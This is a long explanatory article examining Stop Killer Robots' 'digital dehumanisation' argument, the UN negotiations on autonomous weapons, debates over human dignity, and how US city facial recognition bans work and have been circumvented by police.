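# City bans on facial recognition and Stop Killer Robots' "digital dehumanisation" argument

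## How a campaign against autonomous weapons took up facial recognition

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets from sensor data without further human approval. Since about 2020 the coalition has also spoken out against civilian technologies such as facial recognition. It links the two through an idea it calls "digital dehumanisation", which roughly means that software reduces people to data and someone then uses the data in ways that harm them.

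American cities began restricting facial recognition through local legislation in the same period. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first to ban its police and other departments from using the technology, and Boston, Portland and others passed their own laws. Some organisations and people have worked on both causes, but the campaign and the cities have been less connected than their shared arguments might suggest.

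Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images, either to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks, or to find out who someone is, as in a police search. City laws often define the term more broadly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, says many follow Boston's definition, which covers any "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual", as well as capturing other information about a person from their physical features.

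### The treaty the campaign wants

Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and five other organisations founded the campaign in October 2012, according to its *Campaigner's Kit*. Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada prepared this handbook in March 2019 and updated it in February 2020. The campaign initially wanted to ban all "fully autonomous weapons" before any state had built them.

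The campaign has since replaced its call for a single ban with a call for a three-part treaty, described in its *Frequently asked questions*. The treaty would prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those that target people, and any autonomous weapon that cannot be used with meaningful human control, the campaign's standard that a person understands, judges and answers for each use of force. Every other autonomous weapon, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, would stay legal under rules on its predictability, how well its users understand it, and how long and over what area it may operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends much the same split. The campaign says it dropped the word "ban" because a mix of prohibitions and duties covers more weapons than a ban alone.

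How these weapons work helps explain the prohibition on targeting people. After a user activates the weapon, it will for some time attack whatever matches its target profile, the set of sensor readings (heat, shape, weight, movement) that triggers a strike. The user does not know exactly who or what will match, or when or where.

This definition excludes drones whose operators approve each strike and systems that recommend targets for people to attack, such as Israel's Lavender and the US military's Project Maven. Stop Killer Robots objects to such systems too, but concedes that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them. Police cameras that run facial recognition are even further from the definition, and the treaty would not cover them either. The campaign discusses facial recognition to argue about where automation leads, not to draft a rule for cameras.

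The campaign's own material is inconsistent on whether anyone has used a true autonomous weapon yet. Its FAQ says there are no verified reports of a weapon choosing its target, time and place of attack without human approval, but its timeline, *The story so far*, includes a UN report that Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack targets without a data link to an operator. By September 2026, the Citizen Digital news report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* said flatly that countries were already using such weapons.

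### From biased software to digital dehumanisation

Campaigners first wrote about facial recognition as evidence of bias. In the 2020 edition of the Kit, Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom listed the failures of existing software, including facial recognition that performs poorly on people of colour, and asked readers to imagine the same bias in a weapon. Hayley Ramsay-Jones of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist organisation, devoted a section to facial recognition. Ramsay-Jones cited the researcher Joy Buolamwini for an error rate of 34.4% on dark-skinned women, and the British group Big Brother Watch for a London police system that supposedly misidentified more than 98% of the people at a carnival.

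Both of the handbook's figures need qualification. Buolamwini's study tested software that classifies faces by gender, not software that identifies people. Big Brother Watch's figure was the share of the police system's matches that were wrong, not the share of people at the carnival who were misidentified, which would be far more people. The argument that such software fails some groups more than others does not depend on either figure, but an informed opponent could challenge campaigners who repeat the handbook's claims.

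Bias arguments also lose force as software improves. Acheson's chapter contained the beginnings of an argument that applies equally to accurate and inaccurate weapons. Acheson wrote that when a weapon recognises its target by infrared emissions, shape or biometric information, it treats a person as an object, and that this offends human dignity.

The campaign then took its case to people who work on technology. In 2020 it appeared for the first time at RightsCon, Access Now's annual conference on human rights and technology, with an online event on how personal data feeds the development of autonomous weapons. The new vocabulary came from Laura Nolan, a programmer who had resigned from Google over Project Maven and joined ICRAC. In *No Dehumanising Tech*, she described welfare software that denies people basic entitlements, a personnel system that in effect fired a man by mistake, and a US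 immigration tool that officials altered in 2017 so that it always recommended detention. She called autonomous weapons the "only logical end" of this trend. The concept did not start with facial recognition, which was not among her examples.

Isabelle Jones, the campaign's outreach manager, took up facial recognition in early 2021 in her article *Digital Dehumanisation*. The article moved from smart houses through facial recognition and predictive policing to weapons at "the far end of a spectrum of increasing automation". It also called on states to prohibit all systems that use sensors to target people, and described this as one of three pillars of the treaty. The timing suggests that the argument and the proposed prohibition are connected. A separate prohibition on targeting people needs a theory about people as targets, which a ban on every autonomous weapon would not, and digital dehumanisation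 provides that theory.

On 10 June 2021 the campaign returned to RightsCon with a panel on "Preventing Digital Dehumanisation", which drew more than 85 participants. According to Stop Killer Robots' *RightsCon* write-up, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that teaching a machine to tell apples from oranges is nothing like teaching it to tell civilians from combatants, and that the result is crude stereotyping that its makers sell as precision. Sarah Shoker of the University of Waterloo gave the example of targeting categories for "military-aged males", which can include boys as young as 15. The panellists' proposals for civilian systems were fairly mild. They called for data audits, human rights impact assessments and better regulation, and there is no mention of bans in the write-up.

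In November 2021 Amnesty International and the campaign released "Escape the Scan", a filter for Instagram and Facebook that imitated technology an autonomous weapon might use, including facial recognition and movement sensors. A large version ran for two weeks in a shopping centre in east London. In Amnesty International UK's announcement, *Killer robots*, Verity Coyle of Amnesty warned that autonomous weapons would "intensify the digital dehumanisation of society". The two organisations then took a petition to the president of a UN conference in Geneva. Its thousands of signatories asked for human control of weapons and an end to digital dehumanisation.

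By early 2023, the campaign's researcher Catherine Connolly had written an explainer report on digital dehumanisation, and Ramsay-Jones had hosted six videos on the theme, according to SGI. That February, 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica for a conference with digital dehumanisation as its central theme. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* connects the conference to a later meeting of Latin American and Caribbean governments, which Costa Rica hosted on 23 and 24 February. More than 30 of the governments endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent treaty negotiations. They wrote of preventing "further dehumanization of warfare", a phrase close to the campaign's, but it referred to war and did not commit them to a view on cameras or welfare software.

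In 2024 Morris Tidball-Binz, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended that states prohibit any autonomous weapon that includes facial recognition, as well as anti-personnel systems in general.

The campaign's latest version of the argument is broader. Nicole van Rooijen, who became executive director in January 2025, wrote in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* of a "pipeline of harm". It starts with collecting personal data without informed consent, continues with misusing the data for control and feeding it into algorithms that can end up targeting individuals, and ends with autonomous weapons. The campaign widened its mandate to match, adding AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and "the automation of harm by armed actors", and its new mission statement includes countering digital dehumanisation. Its main objective is still a treaty on autonomous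 weapons. Van Rooijen added that the campaign does not aim to be the expert on every stage of the pipeline. This limit is sensible because the early stages cover most of the data economy.

### Who cited the city bans

Within months of San Francisco's vote, others began citing the city as proof that a government can refuse a technology outright, an argument the campaign could easily have made too. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The "plutonium of AI"* (2019), an article in the magazine of the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, opens with the San Francisco ordinance and later turns to the military. It reports that countries developing autonomous weapons argue that facial recognition will help tell civilians from combatants, while minorities fear it will make it harder to hide from persecution. The article ends by suggesting that only a ban may protect people from the technology. It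 mentions neither the campaign nor a weapons treaty modelled on the city's law.

Amnesty International is the firmest link between the city bans and Stop Killer Robots. In 2020 it joined Access Now, the AI Now Institute and others in a statement that welcomed "recent municipal bans" on facial recognition and urged national governments to adopt similar policies. Stop Killer Robots did not sign it. The statement responded to a report by E. Tendayi Achiume, the UN special rapporteur on racism. In another report that year, Achiume cited a submission from the campaign and warned about autonomous weapons. She therefore took up both facial recognition and autonomous weapons while the campaign was still working only on the weapons.

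Early in 2021 Amnesty launched Ban the Scan, a drive against facial recognition that began in New York. Amnesty International USA said New York would join "a growing number of cities and states" with bans, naming Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Vermont. Matt Mahmoudi, Amnesty's researcher on AI and human rights, said other major cities had banned the technology "and New York must do the same." The organisers cited these bans as precedent for a state law against police use and a city law covering all agencies. Jumaane Williams, New York City's public advocate, backed them with a federal study that had found 10 to 100 times more false matches for Black women than for white men. That study is better evidence about identification than anything in the campaign's handbook.

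The law firm McLane Middleton noted that same year that the organisation behind Ban the Scan also sat on the campaign's steering committee. Some individuals were also involved in both efforts. Liz O'Sullivan, who quit the AI company Clarifai in 2019 because it would not rule out work on autonomous weapons, was the first technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, one of the groups at the Ban the Scan launch. The Markup reported that she also advised the campaign as a member of ICRAC. Human Rights Watch, a founder of the campaign, also called for a ban in *Time to Ban Facial Recognition from Public Spaces and Borders* (2023), which cited the European Union's draft AI Act as an encouraging example.

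The campaign itself came close to citing the city bans but did not. Its *Digital Dehumanisation* page carries an interview with Mahmoudi on the "urgent need to #BanTheScan", which in effect endorses Amnesty's drive, but the page mentions no city law. The FAQ, the *Emerging tech and AI* page, Stop Killer Robots' page on racism and the Kit's chapters on bias and racism do not mention one either, even though San Francisco passed its ban between the Kit's first edition and its update. The campaign's timeline for 2019 lists diplomatic meetings, an opinion poll and a gathering in Berlin, but no city ban. A rule against non-military entries cannot explain the gap, because the timeline includes the UN human rights chief's 2021 call for a moratorium on AI that threatens human rights.

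The oddest omission is in *Robots in the Age of Digital Surveillance*, an article the campaign commissioned from Matthew Guariglia, an EFF policy analyst. Guariglia describes how San Francisco police had "several times" requested footage from self-driving cars, then asks what happens when such footage becomes searchable by biometrics. The city's face recognition ban, by then three years old, was a partial answer, but the article doesn't mention it. Local coverage of a fight over armed police robots did make the connection, although those robots were remote-controlled and so not autonomous weapons. San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* included a comment that the ban had set off a series of others, and that police departments elsewhere would take note of the city's refusal to arm robots.

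The two causes are linked by member organisations, a few people and a common set of arguments. The campaign adopted the arguments against facial recognition but did not draw on the city ordinances. A passing mention of them in a speech or newsletter would change little, because the campaign's argument for a treaty does not depend on San Francisco's ban. Anyone who proposes the city bans as a model for a weapons treaty would have to make that case themselves.

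### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty framework in which decisions need consensus, so one government can block the rest. In the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority is enough, the campaign's side wins easily. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records 156 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions in the 2025 vote of the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The full Assembly passed the resolution that December with 164 votes. In the First Committee on 29 October 2026, the count was 163.

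That is a very large majority, but it has not grown since the first such resolution, in 2023, which won 164 votes in the same committee. The resolutions also commit states to little. The 2025 resolution called on CCW members to finish a set of elements for a future agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and a state can vote for that without accepting any prohibition. By the end of 2025, 46 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the existing draft.

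The prohibition on targeting people has made less progress than the treaty as a whole. Austria and the State of Palestine proposed it in Geneva in 2023, and Caribbean governments endorsed it that September. But in March 2025, according to its annual report, the campaign was still complaining that the chair's draft text left the prohibition out.

In September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, whose country was overseeing the Geneva talks, announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text. Citizen Digital reported that Van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The next step was a CCW Review Conference on 16 to 20 November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described a proposal by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru to hold fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and finish with a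 draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW.

The conference ran a day over, and on 21 November governments pledged further talks to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules will be legally binding. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

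## What "digital dehumanisation" means and whether it joins the two technologies

Stop Killer Robots gives its fullest definition of digital dehumanisation in *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation*, a short paper Catherine Connolly wrote in November 2022. Connolly describes digital dehumanisation as a process that turns people into data, which someone or something then uses in decisions or actions that make their lives worse. She adds that the process deprives people of dignity and "removes or replaces human involvement or responsibility". Automated harm occurs when the decisions go against someone.

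The definition has four parts: a system turns a person into data, a decision or action follows from the data, the person suffers as a result, and no human is properly involved or responsible. It is unclear whether the last part is a requirement or just a common result. Stop Killer Robots' 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, on military uses of AI, repeats the definition without the last part. That version covers much of what any bureaucracy does, such as a tax inspector sending someone a penalty notice based on data in a spreadsheet.

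Requiring harm causes a different problem. Connolly concedes that digitising information about people and automating decisions about them is "not always problematic", though it raises the risk of dehumanising and harming them. The concession is sensible, since otherwise even issuing a library card would count as dehumanising. But it means that a bank's software can process two loan applicants in exactly the same way and dehumanise only the one it turns down. If it is wrong to treat a person as a set of numbers, the successful applicant was wronged too. If the wrong is the refusal, it's hard to see what "dehumanisation" adds to "harm".

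Connolly ranks the harms by severity. An algorithm may award unfair exam grades, deny someone a mortgage, or wrongly flag a benefit claimant for fraud. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, and an autonomous weapon can injure or kill. Few people would dispute this order, but it shows only that some harms are worse than others. Connolly also needs to claim that using the exam algorithm and using the weapon are the same kind of wrong.

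### Recognising a person and matching a profile

She supports that claim with an analogy between police software and weapons. In a police search, software turns a face into measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, and compares them with stored faces. If it finds a match, it reports the face as a specific person's, and officers may then arrest that person. An autonomous weapon likewise compares sensor readings with its target profile and attacks if they fit.

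The sequence is the same, but the stored patterns are of different kinds. Police software uses a stored face to identify one person, whereas a weapon's target profile is what Connolly calls "generalised" and describes a type of object, such as something warm, of a certain size, moving in a certain way. The weapon usually classifies a body without any information about whose it is. A weapon triggered by heat or weight therefore doesn't need facial recognition, and even a complete national ban on facial recognition would not affect such weapons.

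People also object to the two technologies for different reasons. Facial recognition identifies them individually, so they lose their anonymity in a crowd, whereas the objection to a target profile is that it doesn't distinguish one individual from another. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the second objection in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He argued that human rights require us to take people seriously as "separate and irreplaceable individuals", and that a generic killing machine makes one person's death indistinguishable from another's.

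By that standard, a weapon that recognised its victim might be less objectionable, and Heyns came close to saying so. He imagined a weapon that could enter a building with many civilians inside, identify an important military commander and attack nobody else. He thought people might keep meaningful control of such a weapon, partly because a human had chosen the specific target. Tidball-Binz, who later held the same UN post, would prohibit the weapon if it used facial recognition.

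The two technologies overlap in places. A weapon could carry a camera and a list of faces, and some face software classifies people instead of identifying them. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) suggests a more practical connection. It says that developing, testing and training AI-based weapons would probably require mass surveillance, so civilian cameras could supply the data. This gives a disarmament group good reason to worry about cameras, but only for weapons that learn from such data, which excludes those with a simple heat trigger.

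### Five test cases

Applying the definition to particular systems shows which of its parts matter most.

| Case | Person turned into data | Decision or action on the data | Harm | Human removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport gate | Yes | Yes | Rarely more than a delay | Partly; staff deal with refusals |
| Correct face match, lawful arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes, loss of liberty | No, if an officer checks and decides |
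| Anti-personnel mine | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heat-sensing sentry gun | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer approving strikes from an algorithm's list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on time and information |

Passport gates, which compare a traveller's face with the photo in the passport, are a clear example of digitisation that does little harm, and for most people they shorten the queue. In its 2025 submission, the campaign most strongly criticises a different use, searching for one face among many, which it says many legal experts consider "wholly incompatible" with human rights law.

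A lawful arrest is a more awkward case for the definition. Suppose police use facial recognition to search for a robber, find the right person, check other evidence and make an arrest. The suspect is worse off, and data led to the arrest. Connolly's example of harm from facial recognition is a wrongful arrest, but her definition doesn't exclude a rightful one. If human involvement doesn't stop something from being digital dehumanisation, this arrest qualifies, and so does one based on a fingerprint.

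Mines, which most states have renounced by treaty, raise the opposite difficulty. If killing someone with a mine is the same wrong, the wrong isn't specifically digital. A mine kills whoever steps on it, with nobody deciding at the time, yet an old pressure mine contains no software and processes no data in any ordinary sense. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded ICRAC, counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons. Connolly herself quotes the Red Cross's observation that the victim, not the user, triggers an autonomous weapon's strike, which is also true of a mine.

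A sentry gun that fires at any warm body in its zone is the clearest of the five cases. It meets every part of the definition without using facial recognition.

The officer with the list is the hardest case. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argued that putting a human in the process is necessary but not enough. The person also needs training, good information and time to deliberate, and must be accountable for the decision. Someone who must quickly approve a stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton". In its submission, the campaign makes this charge about Gaza, citing reports that Israeli personnel approved vast numbers of algorithm-generated targets with minimal scrutiny, and calls the practice digital dehumanisation. The concept therefore includes a practice that, the campaign concedes, its treaty would not cover.

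The cases suggest that human involvement matters more than data. A police officer who arrests someone merely because software returned a name makes much the same mistake as a military officer who approves a strike merely because software listed a target, since both let software make a decision that was theirs to make. This is the best argument for connecting facial recognition with autonomous weapons, although the phrase "digital dehumanisation" emphasises the data instead.

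### Error, bias and dignity

Campaigners often conflate two objections that need separate answers. One is that machines will pick the wrong people, or make more mistakes about some groups than others. The other is that a machine should not make the decision even when it picks the right person. Heyns framed these as "can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

Better software could weaken the objection from error, and the evidence for that objection is also weaker than it looks. Human Rights Watch concludes that autonomous weapons using AI would misidentify people of colour more often, based partly on the same gender-guessing study that the campaign's handbook uses. But guessing gender from a photograph is very different from deciding whether someone is a combatant, and the study has no bearing on a weapon that senses heat. A better example from Human Rights Watch is a targeting system trained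 on military records. Because most fighters in those records are men, the system may learn to mistake male civilians for fighters.

The campaign maintains in its submission that bias in AI "cannot be eliminated". Even if that is true, it doesn't show that machines would do worse than soldiers, who are biased too. Heyns thought the fair comparison was between machines and humans in the same situation. He proposed a version of the Turing test in which experts examine the results of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine carried out. If machines did better, the argument from error would favour machines. Human Rights Watch replies that human operators can learn to check their biases and can face consequences for them.

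One form of the discrimination argument would apply even if the software were perfectly accurate. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, expects states to use autonomous weapons largely in policing and counterterrorism, where the people at risk are often people of colour and Muslim civilians. Better software would not change where governments choose to use these weapons or facial recognition cameras.

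The objection from dignity does not depend on how accurate the technology is, which is a large part of its appeal. Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that it is less vulnerable to "technological fixes" than the objection from error. Koch observes in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics* that it gives opponents a prohibition that stays valid when the technology changes.

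Heyns's version starts from soldiers whom the laws of war allow an enemy to kill but who keep their other rights, including the right to dignity. He argues that dignity requires someone to consider whether killing is necessary in the particular case. Whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon can't do this, because they decide in advance about people they have not encountered. The target is then treated as an object to destroy.

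Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which many regard as a violation of the right to life because it stops a judge from considering the individual. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down. The court relied partly on the passengers' dignity, even though shooting down the plane might have saved people on the ground.

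Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from law. He argues that the laws of war presuppose a human agent because applying them takes interpretation and judgement. In his view, a commander may delegate the decision to kill to another responsible person but not to a machine, however well it performs.

### What critics say about dignity

The most obvious reply is that war was impersonal long before anyone automated it. Artillery crews, for example, kill people they never see. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights* (2015), doubted that many soldiers consider an enemy's moral worth before shooting, and drew a comparison with bullets and guided missiles.

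Heyns's answer to the soldiers was that a human can decide not to kill even when the law permits it. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. Most soldiers will never do anything similar, but an autonomous weapon removes the possibility that one will.

The comparison with artillery is harder to answer. Heyns required deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, not before every shot, so a commander who orders a barrage can meet that requirement. But that commander may know very little about who is in the target area. Someone who switches on a sentry gun for ten minutes in an empty, fenced zone might know more. The difference between the two weapons is then how much the commander knows about the target, time and place, which is a stronger reason to limit where and how long autonomous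 weapons operate than to prohibit all those that target people.

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds the puzzle of a drone that can switch between human and autonomous control. Outsiders can't tell which mode it was in when it killed someone, so they can't tell whether it violated that person's dignity. Heyns's best response is that knowing a machine may one day decide to kill you harms your dignity now, before any attack.

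Other critics think the concept of dignity is too loose to support the argument. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity*, Birnbacher (2016) calls it "an essentially open concept", which helps to explain why people who fiercely disagree with each other can all endorse it. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) reviews this debate in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. She reports that Birnbacher restricts dignity to a few basic rights of individuals, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. On his account, autonomous weapons can violate the dignity of civilians by making them live in dread, but so can remotely controlled missiles and drones.

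Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, argues that someone who programs a machine to kill civilians violates their dignity in the same way as someone who bombs them, so the fault lies in how the weapon is used, not in the weapon itself. Leveringhaus also argues that combatants have no moral claim against being killed in combat. Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) makes the more general objection that supporters of a ban have not agreed on any property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always offends dignity.

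Sharkey supports a ban and agrees that these weapons offend human dignity, but concludes that they are not unique in this. She advises campaigners to use dignity alongside arguments about law and global security. The argument she finds most convincing is that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, though this argument gets weaker as machines improve.

These criticisms weaken the "digital dehumanisation" argument more than Asaro's. Many weapons treat people as coordinates or heat sources, but far fewer strike targets that no person has chosen, which is what Asaro objects to.

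The most serious objection is that autonomous weapons might save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they can be sacrificed in situations where a human would shoot first. Heyns called human compliance with those laws "appallingly low" and accepted that prohibiting the weapons might lead to more deaths. He replied that human rights law already prohibits some measures that would save lives, such as torture.

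The comparison with torture is not very persuasive, because a torture victim has a right not to be tortured, whereas the other side may lawfully kill the enemy soldier in Heyns's example anyway. If the machine really were more accurate, giving the soldier a more dignified death would mean more harm to civilians.

Asaro's better answer is that if software can distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, armies should use it to advise soldiers. That could save many of the same lives and leave the decision with a person. This wouldn't work when an attack comes too fast for anyone to review, but the usual examples are incoming missiles, which the campaign's treaty would let machines shoot down.

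*Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), by Renic and Schwarz, challenges the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons. It argues that supporters of this case often rely on an idealised picture of the weapons, and that systematic killing by machine erodes the moral restraint of the people who carry it out.

How much of this applies to facial recognition depends on how the police use it. Asaro suggested in 2012 that similar arguments might cover automated arrest, surveillance and deportation, and Heyns wanted meaningful human control to guide the use of AI in general. Both would have grounds to object if a face match alone determined whether someone went to jail. But if a detective treats the match as a lead and investigates, a person makes the decision, and the argument from delegation does not apply. A complete ban on police use needs other reasons, and the strongest is the harm to privacy and protest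 when a government can identify anyone in a crowd.

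## What the city bans forbid and how they have held up

San Francisco banned facial recognition mainly over privacy and race. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who sponsored the ban, wrote in a draft for the San Francisco Board of Supervisors that the technology would worsen racial injustice and "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". He concluded that its dangers substantially outweighed its supposed benefits. *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, by Ellis, quotes his comment to CNN that "none of us want to live in a police state".

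The board approved the ordinance by 8 votes to 1 on 14 May 2019, according to VentureBeat (2019), with a confirming vote due a week later. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, cast the only vote against it and said amendments had not settled her concerns about public safety. "I worry about politicizing these decisions", she said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also criticised the ban. The supervisors spent that day's debate on the burden that the rest of the ordinance might place on the police, the transit system and other agencies, and did not debate the ban itself.

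### What the San Francisco law says

Most of the ordinance covers surveillance technology in general, including licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and crime-forecasting software. A department that wants such a tool must first report on its likely impact. A city technology committee then drafts a policy for its use and holds a public hearing, and the supervisors vote on the policy. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the law to the false arrest of Denise Green, whom police stopped after a licence-plate reader misread her plate. Her case helps to explain why the law covers so many tools.

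Facial recognition does not go through this process. The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology, or information obtained from it. A department therefore can't buy the software, keep a copy it already owns or log in to someone else's. Peskin's draft defined the technology almost as broadly as Boston later did, so both unlocking a phone and searching a crowd count as facial recognition.

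San Francisco's ban applies only to the city's own departments. Private companies can still use facial recognition, as MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* pointed out, and so can federal agencies at the airport and the port. The district attorney and the sheriff can also exempt themselves by certifying in writing that they need a surveillance tool for an investigation or prosecution. The board of supervisors may then call a hearing and ask them to explain, but the code gives the board no veto.

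### iPhones and mugshots

After the vote, city staff began to list the surveillance technology they already had, and found a lot of it in the phones they carried. Lee Hepner, an aide to Peskin, told Wired that city-issued iPhones with Face ID had become illegal even with the feature turned off (quoted in Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban*, 2019). The ban on retaining the technology covered any device that contained it.

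Wired also reported that the police had to disable a system for matching mugshots. The phones were an embarrassing oversight, but the mugshot system was exactly what the law was meant to stop. Peskin, who sponsored the ban, learned of the system only because departments had to review the technology they had.

In December 2019, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to amend the *Administrative Code* so that departments could keep some products with built-in facial recognition. The manufacturer must have installed the feature as standard, it must be impossible to delete, and nobody may use it. The department must also need the product's other functions for essential work and must not have acquired the product for its facial recognition. Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) explained that city workers could therefore keep their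 iPhones but had to type in a passcode. Brookline, Massachusetts, wrote a similar provision into its own ban.

The law's wording also became less clear on a more important matter, whether departments may use matches made by other agencies. Peskin's draft outlawed information from any facial recognition, whoever ran the software. The current code refers to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this might not cover a match that another agency made on its own computers. But the code also excuses departments that receive such information by accident, as long as they did not ask for it and they log it. There would be little need for that exception if departments could freely ask for outside matches, and the police department accepts that such requests break the law.

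The amendment also weakened enforcement. Anyone affected by a violation can sue the city, but must first give it written notice, and has no case if the department corrects the problem within 30 days. A successful plaintiff gets a court order and can recover legal fees, but the enforcement section provides no damages and no fine for the officer. These remedies suit a continuing violation, such as an illegal system on a police server, but are of little use against a single search, which takes minutes and which the person in the photo will probably never hear about.

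### How far the model spread

Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California soon passed their own bans, and *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) lists Boston, Minneapolis and New Orleans among the later ones. Many followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Austin's council banned the technology that June in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants.

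The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 of these laws in January 2021. In May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont. According to News From The States, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gave the number as "at least 20 jurisdictions" in a lawsuit it filed in June 2026. The counts may not use the same criteria, but they suggest that the movement grew mostly within two years and has barely grown since.

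The laws differ in whom they cover, and even more in what they allow police to accept from others:

| City | Who may not use it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | City departments | Accidental receipt of a match, if the department logs it |
| Austin | City employees | Use in cases of imminent danger, if the city manager approves |
| Pittsburgh | City government | Use of other governments' databases and software |
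| Madison, Wisconsin | City government | Use of matches from businesses, according to police |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | City government | Use of matches from other police agencies but not businesses, according to police |
| Portland, Oregon | City government and businesses open to the public | Use that another law requires |

Portland's ban, passed in September 2020, was the broadest of these six and the only one to cover shops and restaurants. Businesses fought it. The Markup reported that Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000, while the Portland Business Alliance wanted exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. Customs officers can still scan faces at the airport because the ban has an exception for legal duties.

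Pittsburgh's ban is at the other extreme. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the bill under protest, called it "window dressing" and told colleagues that the city's police were already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and would continue to.

Officials in six of the 17 places told The Markup, or had said publicly, that police could still get information from facial recognition. Some of these gaps were deliberate, as in Pittsburgh. Others depend on how the law is interpreted. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, thought the department could use matches from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that Northampton's ban forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and has "no carve-outs".

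### Asking the neighbours

San Francisco's ban had its first public test in September 2020, when a facial recognition match turned up in a gun case. Police had sent other agencies a bulletin with a photo of the suspect. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the photo through its facial recognition software and sent back a name. The police said several officers had already recognised the man. Mike Sena, the centre's director, told The Markup that the city's ban did not apply to the centre, which ran a face search whenever it received an identification request.

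The police denied having asked for a search in that case, but MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that San Francisco officers had explicitly asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban took effect. In 2020 and 2021, two officers sent requests about robbery, assault and stabbing suspects to an intelligence centre, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. The city imposed no consequences on the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

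Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, suspected a much more common workaround. He said police could circulate "be on the lookout" flyers knowing that a neighbouring force might run the photos through facial recognition without being asked. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The 2020 gun case shows that this could happen, but not that officers relied on it.

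Austin's police used outside help more often and with more success. MacMillan found that they had received results from at least 13 face searches by police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander's police subscribed to Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images from social media and other websites. Austin officers asked for the search by email in at least six cases between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven others, Leander police sent results without a clear request. One Austin detective wrote that the robbery unit had recommended the Leander officer who ran most of the searches. Another officer replied to a set of photos, "That's him! Thank you very much," and prosecutors later charged the man in them with aggravated assault.

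Austin's council had tried to prevent this by banning "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as the software itself. The ban failed in these cases because officers ignored it and nobody was checking, not because the text left a loophole. The police department said it had not authorised the searches and would investigate.

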